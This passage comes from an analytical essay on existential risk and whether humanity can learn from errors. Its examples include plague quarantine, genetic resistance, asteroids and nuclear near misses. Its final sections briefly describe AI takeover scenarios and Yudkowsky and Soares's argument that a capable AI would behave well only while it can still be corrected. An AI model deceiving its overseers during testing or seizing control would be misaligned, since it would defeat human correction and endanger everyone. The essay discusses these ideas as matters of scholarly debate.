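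It is harder to tell how much quarantine helped. HumanProgress' *Centers of Progress, Pt. 37* notes that plague returned to Ragusa in 1391 and 1397. European cities suffered outbreaks for about 350 years after the Black Death. Later outbreaks often killed a smaller share of people, but that may be because the bacterium changed or people became more resistant. Historians cannot isolate the effect of quarantine without a similar port that took no measures to compare with Ragusa.

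Ragusa is still a clear example of institutions adapting, because its leaders kept revising their rules between outbreaks. They could do this because perhaps a third of the city had survived the 1348 outbreak, and its government and trading partners remained.

### The dispute over genetic resistance to plague

A plague as deadly as the Black Death could have favoured any gene variant that helped people survive. In *Evolution of immune genes is associated with the Black Death* (2022), Klunk, Vilgalys and colleagues looked for such variants in DNA from 206 people buried in London and Denmark. The Londoners had died before, during or after the pandemic. A protective variant should have been unusually rare among the plague victims and more common among people who lived later.

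The researchers began with 201 variants whose frequency in London had changed substantially. They kept the 19 that followed the expected pattern, then checked which had also changed sharply in Denmark. One remained, near *ERAP2*, a gene that helps the immune system recognise infected cells. They estimated a selection coefficient of 0.43, 50 times the median that Akbari and colleagues found. They interpreted this to mean that people with two protective copies were about 40 per cent more likely to survive the Black Death than people with none. For example, if half the people with no protective copies survived, about 70 per cent of those with two would have.

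They also took white blood cells from 25 living people and infected the cells with plague bacteria. Cells from people with more copies of the variant limited the bacteria's growth better.

*Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death* (Barton, Santander and colleagues, 2023) reported serious problems with the statistics. Barton and colleagues shuffled the London samples at random between "before" and "after", which should have erased any effect of the plague. Yet 7 per cent of the shuffles gave a stronger overall signal in the immune genes than the real data did. They suspected the signal came from differences in how thoroughly the laboratory had read different parts of the genome. They also found an error in the method Klunk and colleagues had used to estimate how common each variant was. The *ERAP2* variant made up 46.6 per cent of gene copies in England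 between 2,000 and 1,000 years ago and 43.8 per cent in people of British and Irish ancestry today, a difference small enough to be chance.

Vilgalys, Klunk and colleagues accepted and corrected the error in *Reply to Barton et al* (2023). *ERAP2* was still their strongest candidate. When they shuffled the London and Danish samples together, only 0.68 per cent of the shuffles matched the signal in both places. They argue that the variant helped people during the plague but was harmful at other times, since it raises the risk of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. A brief rise in its frequency followed by a slow decline could leave little net change over 2,000 years. They also concede that small samples may have inflated their selection coefficient.

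Other medieval cemeteries have given the idea little support. *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* (Hui, Scheib and colleagues, 2024) found no unusual change in a major group of immune genes, though only 50 of its 275 genomes were good enough for part of the comparison. *Urbanization and genetic homogenization in the medieval Low Countries* compared 239 earlier genomes from the Belgian city of Sint-Truiden with 46 later ones and did not find the signal either.

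The Black Death is also a poor explanation for an older candidate, the variant *CCR5-Δ32*. Akbari and colleagues date the variant's rise to between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. Plague already existed in the region then and could have favoured the variant, but the medieval pandemic came too late to have caused this rise.

The laboratory results make it plausible that *ERAP2* affects how people fight plague, but there is only weak evidence that the Black Death rapidly changed how common the variant was. The original estimate concerns which Europeans were more likely to survive. Even if correct, it does not imply that Europeans would have died out without the variant.

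### Thirty thousand years of downturns

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond plague in Europe and compares population declines over 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. Nobody counted prehistoric populations, so the study uses more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates instead. Archaeologists get these dates by measuring how much radioactive carbon is left in charcoal, bone and other remains. A larger population usually leaves more remains, so a period with many dated remains probably had more people than one with few.

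The researchers combined the dates from each region into a curve of human activity and compared it with a model of steady growth. They simulated the model 1,000 times to see how far the curve might stray by chance. They counted a downturn wherever the real curve fell significantly below expectation, and found 154.

They scored each downturn for resistance, or how little activity fell, and resilience, or how much of the loss people had made up by the end. If *b* is activity at the start, *x* is the lowest point and *e* is activity at the end, the scores are:

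resistance = 1 − 2(*b* − *x*) / (*b* + (*b* − *x*))

resilience = 2(*b* − *x*) / ((*b* − *x*) + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. Resistance would be 1 if activity had not fallen, and resilience would be 1 if it had returned exactly to 100.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 downturns lasted more than 500. In about a third, activity fell by more than half. Only 14 per cent ended with activity back at its starting level; the others often fell short because another downturn interrupted the recovery. The median resilience was 0.64, which corresponds to recovering about 78 per cent of the loss.

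Riris and colleagues found that regions with more frequent downturns tended to resist later ones better and recover from them more fully. The link was stronger for resistance than for recovery. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people who lived mainly by foraging, and the researchers suggest that this repeated exposure made them more resilient.

In the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024), Riris offers two explanations for this resilience. Communities may have adapted by learning from each downturn and preparing for the next. Alternatively, groups that already had useful technologies and social structures may have survived while others did not, making those traits more common. In that case, the surviving population would look better adapted partly because less prepared communities had failed.

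The study left out regions with no reported downturns, and 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear cause. The curves also measure activity in a place regardless of who lived there, so a valley would seem to recover if everyone in it died and strangers moved in. Some apparent resilience may therefore be resettlement by people who were protected by distance.

The link between frequency and resistance may come partly from how frequency is measured. The methods section describes frequency as a downturn's number in its region's sequence divided by that downturn's length. The fourth downturn in a region would count as 40 per thousand years if it lasted a century, but only 10 if it lasted four centuries. Short downturns therefore score as frequent, and they also leave less time for activity to fall. The resilience score is also flawed, because it drops when activity ends well above its starting level.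 In the Caribbean, Korea and central China, 39 per cent of downturns had negative scores for this reason, although people had recovered unusually well after them.

The median of 98 years also does not mean that people usually had a century to adapt. Radiocarbon dates are too imprecise to reveal a disaster that lasted a few weeks, and the researchers excluded downturns of ten years or less from their statistical models. A sudden massacre followed by a century of slow regrowth could look like one long downturn. The study is good evidence that many populations recovered from repeated losses over generations, but much weaker evidence that the hazards behind those losses were slow.

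### Epidemics in the Americas

The unfamiliar diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas arrived one after another. Smallpox reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in 1518 and Mexico in 1520. Measles followed in Mexico in the 1530s. Huge epidemics of a disease the Aztecs called *cocoliztli* struck in 1545 and 1576, and researchers still debate its cause. If Koch and colleagues are right that about 90 per cent of the indigenous population had died by around 1600, the population halved about once every 33 years on average.

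These losses were slow enough, at least in principle, for people to adapt, and some did. In *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs* (2015), the historian Paul Kelton describes how Cherokee communities isolated themselves and avoided travel when smallpox was near. Smallpox survivors were also immune to the disease for life, but this did not protect them against measles, and their children could still catch smallpox when it returned.

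When an epidemic struck a population that had never been exposed to the disease, adults fell ill along with children. People who might have survived with food, water and care often had no healthy adult to provide them. A disease that returned every generation was less destructive in this way because some adults were already immune.

Disease was also only part of the cause. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci argued in *Conquest* (2008) that forced labour and social disruption had destroyed most of Hispaniola's native population before smallpox arrived. In what is now New Mexico, Matthew Liebmann and colleagues (2016) found that the population of the Jemez pueblos stayed high for decades after first contact with the Spanish, then fell by more than 80 per cent between the 1620s, when missionaries settled there, and 1680. Colonists in many places took people's land, moved them into crowded settlements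 and made them work through epidemics, so those who wanted to scatter, as the Florentines in Boccaccio's story did, were often not free to do so.

There is also some evidence of genetic change. John Lindo and colleagues (2016) compared the DNA of living Tsimshian people with that of relatives who lived on the coast of British Columbia before European contact. Variants of one immune gene were very common before contact and much rarer afterwards. The researchers suggest that these variants were an adaptation to older local diseases that became a disadvantage against European ones.

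Many indigenous peoples survived, and in many places their numbers eventually grew again. Many indigenous communities had generations to adapt, but unlike Ragusa, which governed itself and revised its rules between outbreaks, they had little control over where they lived, what they ate or how hard they worked.

### Adaptation as a race

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population is shrinking towards extinction because its environment has changed, but a genetic adaptation spreads quickly enough to stop the decline. The population then recovers as better-adapted individuals multiply. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt worked out the theory in 1995 and found that rescue was most likely in a large, genetically diverse population that was not too badly suited to the new conditions, as *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* explains. Laboratory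 experiments have since confirmed the importance of these factors. Clear examples in the wild are rare, partly because it is hard to show that a change is genetic, according to *Evolutionary rescue*, a review covering conservation and medicine.

The simplest version has no adaptation at all. If a fraction *w* of the population remains after each period, a starting population *N*₀ falls to *N*₀*w*ᵗ after *t* periods. It reaches a critical size *N*c after

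*t* = log(*N*c / *N*₀) / log *w*.

If the human population halves in each period, *w* is 0.5. Falling from 8 billion to an assumed critical size of 1,000 people, a factor of 8 million, would then take about 23 periods.

| Time per halving | Time from 8 billion to about 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| One generation (28 years) | About 640 years |
| One year | 23 years |
| One week | About five months |
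| One day | About three weeks |

Ragusa introduced quarantine 29 years after its first plague, which would be too slow if a hazard halved the world's population every year. Modern institutions can work much faster. In 2020 Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 47 weeks after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. If the world's population had halved every year, more than 4 billion people would still have been alive after those 47 weeks. With a halving every week, fewer than 1,000 would have been left after about half that time.

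A large population gives little extra time to adapt. The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has about eight billion now, which is three doublings. A hazard that halved the population every week would therefore take only about three weeks longer to kill everyone now than it would have in 1800.

People would probably adapt during the decline, so the rate of loss might fall. Suppose the population halves in the first year, and that adaptation then makes the decline 10 per cent slower each year. In the second year the population falls by 0.9 of a halving, to about 54 per cent of its size, then by 0.81 of a halving, and so on. If adaptation slows the decline by a share *a* each year, the total number of halvings is

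1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + … = 1/*a*.

| Yearly slowing of the decline | Total halvings | Population levels off near |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 250 million |
| 10% | 10 | 7.8 million |
| 5% | 20 | 7,600 |
| 4% | 25 | 240 |

To stay above 1,000 people, humanity would have to slow the decline by about 4.4 per cent a year. If the population halved every week, people would have to slow the decline by the same percentage each week. In this model, the outcome therefore depends on how quickly people adapt compared with how quickly they die, not on the hazard's speed alone.

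The rates are invented, 1,000 is only a convenient threshold, and real declines are less regular. An epidemic may slow by itself as survivors become scattered, whereas a famine may speed up as farms and transport fail. Small populations are also more vulnerable to accidents, and they may adapt more slowly, as *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* points out. In animals and plants, this is partly because a small population has less genetic variation for selection to work on. For humans, the larger worry is losing many of the people who could develop a treatment or keep the power on.

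*Evolutionary tracking is determined by differential selection on demographic rates* explains that a declining population can also survive through immigration from a healthier one, which biologists call demographic rescue. A worldwide hazard would leave no healthier population to supply immigrants, so the shrinking population could rely only on its own adaptation.

People have a large advantage because they don't have to rely on genes to adapt. They can change what they do before they understand why it works, as Ragusa's council did. But this still takes time. If a hazard killed everyone within a day of people first noticing it, neither genetic nor institutional adaptation could begin.

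### Slow routes to catastrophe

A very slow hazard might seem harmless by comparison. Liu, Lauta and Maas, the three writers of *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, disagree, since they think gradual processes can also contribute to an existential catastrophe. They describe risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Vulnerability is a weakness within society that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is where the two meet. If a government halved a hazard but its policies doubled society's vulnerability, the risk would be unchanged, though nobody can measure these quantities reliably.

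Liu, Lauta and Maas give artificial intelligence as one example. Automated cyberattacks, computer-generated propaganda and unemployment from automation would not individually end humanity. But together they might damage trust and international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with climate change or an engineered disease. Liu, Lauta and Maas also worry that a simple technical fix could tempt officials to put off harder reforms.

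The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the *decisive* type, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe, for instance by taking control. In the *accumulative* type, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a further shock, which it might otherwise have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

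In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how an existential catastrophe could happen slowly, without a final shock. Governments and companies have had to meet many human needs because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Competition would push each company or government to keep replacing people, even if everyone disliked the overall result. Eventually people might lose any effective say over their future, even if no AI system had planned it.

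Slow harms can give people time to notice and correct them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases, and the ozone layer is now recovering. People can therefore act on a slow global danger before it becomes a catastrophe, which is a reason not to treat every harmful trend as an existential risk.

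But people may notice a harm without correcting it. Scientists have measured atmospheric carbon dioxide directly since 1958, and its concentration is still rising. A remedy for one problem can also make a slower one worse. Riris and colleagues cite the Greenland Norse, whose shift to seafood first protected them against failed harvests but later made them more vulnerable to a cooling climate.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is a harder challenge to the reply because people in it lose the power to make corrections. Voters might notice their loss of influence but no longer have enough to change the policy. Indigenous communities under colonial rule faced a version of this problem, though outsiders imposed it by force. The ozone case was easier because governments kept full power to regulate the gases and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

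The case for slow existential catastrophe rests mostly on hypothetical scenarios, with no known precedent for the whole species. It is also unclear whether people would let such a process continue until catastrophe, since many would have strong reasons to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over economies, governments and culture, so that any decline becomes visible while people can still reverse it.

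## Learning from errors that someone survives

People usually adapt before a hazard returns by learning from the last time it struck. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified the fleet against the causes they thought most likely, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Engineers then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights, until the cabin split. The repeated pressure had fatigued the metal and started a crack at the corner of an opening. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and rival manufacturers also used the findings.

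Trial and error of this kind requires a failure that people recognise, survivors who can identify its cause, and another attempt to apply the lesson. The survivors need not have been in the accident themselves. Everyone aboard both Comets died, and engineers on the ground learned from the crashes. After the first crash, Comets flew again before the engineers had found the cause, and a second one crashed. Learning is also harder when harm appears slowly. People who worked with asbestos often developed cancer decades later, by which time millions more had been exposed.

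### Bostrom's argument against reacting

Bostrom describes the reactive approach to risk as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. He calls it "unworkable" for existential risks because nobody could learn from the error. He wants people to anticipate new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before a disaster shows the need for it. He doubts that this will come naturally, because people may not take the danger seriously enough when nobody has witnessed such a disaster, and a country that pays to reduce the danger shares the benefit with everyone else.

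He sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds, three of which refer to "posthumanity", a future society of people whose abilities and lifespans technology has greatly extended. The last column of this table applies the requirements of trial and error to each kind.

| Kind | Outcome | Why trial and error fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Humanity dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nobody survives |
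| Crunch | Humanity lives on but can never reach posthumanity | Survivors may know what went wrong but cannot put it right |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form | Whoever controls the outcome may prevent another attempt |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people now value | People may not recognise the failure, because their values have changed too |

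Only a bang necessarily leaves no survivors. In Bostrom's other three categories, the problem is that the damage is permanent. His definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanence, so by definition nobody can correct one afterwards, but this doesn't help identify which hazards could cause one. His argument is more useful before the event, because anyone considering an action that might have such an outcome cannot count on fixing it later.

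Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, extends the argument with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea that animals and people "learn to learn". Because errors are harmful, they form habits that solve a whole class of problems, so they don't have to make a mistake over each one. Burton thinks existential risk rules out learning to learn as well, because people form such habits by first making mistakes.

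Nobody could learn from human extinction afterwards, but some lessons from smaller accidents also apply to existential risks. Engineers have learned from aircraft, dams and reactors that backups should not share a weakness, and that workers hide mistakes if their managers punish them for reporting them. *Towards a philosophy of safety*, an essay by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, points out that the US aviation regulator encourages anonymous reports and can be more lenient with people who report their own violations. An organisation handling a dangerous virus could adopt the same practice without suffering a pandemic first, though it wouldn't learn this way whether the practice was good enough to prevent one.

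### Wildavsky's defence of error

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Four days later, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* defending his view that trying to eliminate risk is dangerous. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacks the rule that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. He writes that "without error there is no learning" and that anyone who must know in advance how an action will turn out can do nothing new.

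The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. If regulators allow fewer trials, engineers find fewer mistakes and leave more of them uncorrected, which can harm safety as well as progress. Wildavsky thought a ban on error would have stopped the development of the steam engine. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers used what they learned from the explosions to write safety codes that made such accidents rare.

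In his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky added that people who forbid new trials keep the old hazards. The polio vaccine is an example. In 1955 an American company, Cutter Laboratories, mistakenly sold vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Health officials traced the cases to the company, and the government tightened its tests and let vaccination continue. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from more than 38,000 in 1954 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962. A rule against any vaccine that might cause harm would have prevented the ten deaths, but many more people would have died of polio.

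Foresight also requires a lot of knowledge. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that preventing a harm requires knowing what it will be, how probable it is and what would stop it without making things worse. They contrast this with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. Resilience depends on resources with many uses, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and good communications, which people can build up without predicting what they will need them for.

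Wildavsky argues that guarding against every conceivable danger is so expensive that small firms drop out, leaving a few large organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way. If that response is wrong, they all make the same mistake. Precautions could therefore prevent many small failures while making a shared one more likely, much as closer trade can reduce local famines but also spread disease.

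### Errors people can afford

A reader of Crawford's essay recommended Wildavsky's work to him. Crawford replied in the comments that he largely agreed, but that with an existential risk "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes". He added that the worse the risk, the more people need to analyse and plan beforehand. Wildavsky's method assumes that people can recover from the error, as they can in each of his examples.

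In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky partly allows for this reply. He accepts that relying entirely on resilience would overwhelm people's capacity to respond, and he would guard in advance against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils. Human extinction is surely among the most dangerous. But he objects to adding extra caution for the worst outcomes. A proper risk assessment already accounts for how bad and how probable each outcome is, so an analyst who then decides to "be conservative" counts the badness twice.

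*Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the potential damage, the less probable a risk has to be before people should take it seriously. Wildavsky's objection does not refute this. An ordinary calculation of expected deaths gives two accidents equal weight if one would kill a thousand times as many people but is a thousand times less probable. People can also take a risk seriously by studying it before going ahead, without forbidding the activity.

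A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose engineers must make *m* errors before they master a technology, and each error has a probability *f* of killing everyone. The probability that humanity survives the learning is

(1 − *f*)ᵐ.

Humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten errors if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance (*f*) of being fatal to the species, but only a 35 per cent chance if *f* is 1 in 10. For aircraft *f* is effectively zero, so engineers can learn from crashes without risking extinction. Wildavsky could reply that giving up a technology is risky too. If mastering it would remove more than one percentage point of extinction risk from other sources, the ten errors in the 99 per cent case would be worth making for survival alone. The model is not enough to decide whether to proceed, since nobody knows *f* for a technology that does not exist yet, but a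 person who thinks *f* might be 1 in 10 has a good reason to find out more before the first trial.

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks *f* is zero, or nearly so. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that people lack the power to build a weapon that would annihilate humanity, and that they could recover from their mistakes. He would revive the approach of Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, who asked during the Cold War how people could rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter to a half of the world's population. Fuller says that planning for the aftermath was politically easier than disarmament and produced useful inventions even though the war never came.

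He also prefers tools that are easy to repair to tools built to withstand every stress their designers foresee. This is sensible when the failure is a surprise and someone survives to repair the tool. But Kahn's war would leave billions of people alive at today's population, so planning for it doesn't prepare us for a hazard that would kill everyone. Fuller's argument depends on his first claim, that no human invention could kill everyone, and he asserts it without examining the candidates. His main example of a useful invention, the internet, is also doubtful. He says engineers developed it so that communications would survive a nuclear attack. That was the aim of some early research at RAND, but the people who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to share scarce computers.

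Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, suggests that the choice between resilience and prevention depends on the threat. He finds that both could be effective against the plague in Venice, but thinks prevention may be more effective than resilience against artificial intelligence and hostile extraterrestrials. That fits the model, because Venice, like Ragusa, had survivors who could revise its quarantine rules after each outbreak.

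### Smaller harms, other species and controlled tests

People can sometimes learn from a hazard before it causes a full-scale failure. Burton's example is the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Bostrom classes ozone thinning as an endurable risk, but Burton objects that people can say this only with hindsight. He argues that if governments had ignored the damage, the chemicals responsible might eventually have caused an existential catastrophe.

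In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world where production of the chemicals kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. This would have been terrible for people and crops, but the simulation doesn't show that humanity would have died out. Burton's account of how governments corrected the error is better supported. The 1987 agreement required only partial cuts in the chemicals, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence grew. They could do this because the smaller harm had the same cause as the larger one and appeared decades before the larger one would have.

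Bostrom cites an estimate that 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. He also describes an accident in Australia, where researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. No human fell ill, and scientists learned that a genetic change could make a pox virus deadlier and help it overcome a vaccine. They suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier too, but nobody could safely check. The researchers published their work, so anyone who wanted to make a weapon could learn the same thing.

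Scientists can sometimes make a trial safer instead of looking for a smaller disaster to learn from. In 1975, at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms and to confine others to secure laboratories. The US government issued strict rules the next year, then relaxed them as experiments went ahead without harm. Crawford cites Asilomar as a sensible temporary halt because it lasted only until people had worked out safety procedures. He also warns that foresight has limits. At first nobody guessed that X-rays might be harmful. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, did foresee that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed the drugs anyway.

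### Asteroid impacts

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of roughly 500 kilotons of TNT. Nobody died, but about 1,500 people needed medical care, many of them cut by glass after going to the window to look at the flash. People can learn from this to stay away from windows after such a flash, but doing so would give little protection against an asteroid ten kilometres wide.

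Small impacts say more about how often larger ones happen. In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues used satellite records of about 300 explosions in the upper atmosphere to estimate *N*, the number of impacts each year with an energy of at least *E* kilotons:

*N* = 3.7 × *E*^(−0.9).

The satellites mostly detected objects between one and ten metres wide. The next table compares the formula, extrapolated far beyond those sizes, with estimates based on larger asteroids and on craters.

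| Impact | Energy in megatons | Average interval from the formula | Estimate from asteroids and craters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the 1908 explosion at Tunguska in Siberia | 10 | 1,100 years | Centuries to a few thousand years |
| Asteroid one kilometre wide | 60,000 | 3 million years | About 500,000 years |
| Like the impact at the end of the age of the dinosaurs | 100 million | 2 billion years | About 100 million years |

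The formula works well for Tunguska, but it makes the largest impact look about 20 times rarer than it is, because asteroid sizes do not follow one smooth curve. Someone who knew only about the small impacts would have been far too reassured about the large ones.

Astronomers have better evidence because they can look for large asteroids directly. In 1994 they watched the fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth, which helped persuade American politicians that the danger was real. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and by 2011 it had. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The survey has largely replaced a statistical estimate with a list of objects and their orbits, which astronomers could not have compiled from any number of small impacts.

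Evidence about the consequences of a large asteroid impact comes from the one 66 million years ago. Geologists have found its crater in Mexico and its debris around the world, and palaeontologists can see which species disappeared. People are learning from a disaster that wiped out the non-avian dinosaurs.

In September 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide. The impact shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. If the spacecraft had missed, NASA could have built another. The test makes it more credible that people could deflect an asteroid of that size with enough warning. A ten-kilometre asteroid has some 240,000 times the volume, so deflecting one would be a very different task.

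### Nuclear war

There is no record of past nuclear wars, as there is of asteroid impacts, from which to calculate how often they happen or how many people survive. Even well-informed people have had to judge the risk without one. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy once put the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union between one in three and one in two. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

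Nuclear-armed governments have had near misses and learned from some of them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the next year the two governments set up a direct line. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. The United States then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air.

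Other lessons led to fixes that removed one cause of false alarms but left others in place. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. The military then built a separate facility for such tests. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, which the new facility could not have prevented.

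Secrecy can also delay the learning. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story became widely known in the West only about 40 years later. Until then, American officials were drawing lessons from the crisis without knowing about what may have been its most dangerous moment. Historians still disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

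A near miss can reveal how a nuclear war might start, but not whether leaders would stop after the first few explosions or what would happen to the climate and the food supply. Researchers have followed about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950, and their findings on radiation and cancer apply to survivors of any nuclear explosion, because human bodies respond in the same way. But the burning of two cities reveals little about how the climate and the food supply would change if hundreds burned.

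That effect depends largely on smoke. For decades after 1945, military planners mostly ignored the possibility that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists raised it only in 1982 and 1983, after both superpowers had built arsenals large enough to cause it. Since then they have looked for smaller fires to learn from. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, some of the scientists who had warned of a nuclear winter expected the smoke to rise high and disrupt the Asian monsoon. Most of it stayed low and soon washed out of the air. But in 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires absorbed sunlight, warmed up and climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, as the nuclear winter models predict. The wildfires put roughly 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, whereas the worst nuclear scenarios assume 150 million tonnes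 of soot.

Calculations and war games can partly substitute for experience, but they include only what their designers have thought of. The physicists of 1945 were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 their successors expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the explosion. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020). Physicists could correct the 1954 error because humanity survived it, which would not have been possible if the bomb had ignited the atmosphere.

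### When a small lesson applies to a large disaster

The asteroid and nuclear cases suggest that lessons from a small disaster apply to a larger one when the same mechanism causes the harm in both. Radiation damages a survivor's cells whether one bomb has exploded or a thousand. The lessons fail when a larger event causes harm through a new mechanism, as when an asteroid impact is large enough to darken the sky worldwide. People can't tell from a small event where that threshold lies unless they already have a theory of what happens beyond it.

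For past experience to help, the remedy also has to work in the new disaster. A government that had handled ten regional famines well by importing grain would benefit very little from that experience if harvests failed everywhere, because there would be little grain to import.

Learning from a near miss also requires people to treat it as a warning, but they often take it as reassurance. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people, including NASA staff, judged the manager of a space mission that had narrowly escaped disaster through luck. They rated that manager almost as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. NASA had made a similar mistake with its space shuttles. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, so managers came to regard this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 foam damage destroyed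 the shuttle *Columbia* and killed its seven astronauts. Officials who conclude from a harmless nuclear false alarm that the system works may be worse prepared than if the alarm had never happened.

### A single attempt with AI

Researchers disagree about whether people can learn to control artificial intelligence by trial and error. In one of Bostrom's examples, programmers ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A much weaker system with the same badly specified goal would waste some computing time, and its programmers could correct the mistake.

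Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that corrections of this kind will not be enough. In their view, engineers can make many mistakes with systems too weak to take control, but their methods must work on the first system strong enough to kill everyone. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair in space. They also expect a sufficiently capable system to behave well while people can correct it, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave once they cannot.

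In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, over decades, as electricity did. People would then face its failures one at a time and could correct them. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures to stop a superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay from the institute, adds that such measures mainly burden companies that make useful tools, although the harm comes from a few people who misuse them.

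An American Enterprise Institute essay on AI applies Wildavsky's principle that safety and danger exist in the same objects and practices. An AI system that helps an attacker find weaknesses in software can also help a defender repair them, so restricting it also takes away some safety. The essay quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who says that extinction by AI is only one of many distant possibilities and should not impress anyone very much. This is a fair warning against fixing on a single story about the future, but a distant possibility that would kill everyone deserves more attention than a harmless one.

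Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they do not try to assign probabilities to the alternatives. Their forecast could therefore be right about the most likely course of events and still leave a substantial chance of the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sharp threshold that separates every survivable failure from a fatal one. If AI systems became dangerous gradually, some would do serious harm while people could still shut them down, and engineers would have failures to study.

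Experience with weaker systems can narrow this disagreement but probably not end it. If corrections made to one generation of systems kept working on the next, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would become more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that all those systems were too weak to resist correction.

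## How a hazard could reach every human

Step 4 of the argument is the claim that some possible hazards would reach everyone too fast for people to adapt or for survivors elsewhere to help. No hazard has ever done this to humanity, so researchers have to use physics, biology and computer models to work out how one might. The hardest part is usually explaining how it would reach the last few people.

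### Three layers of defence

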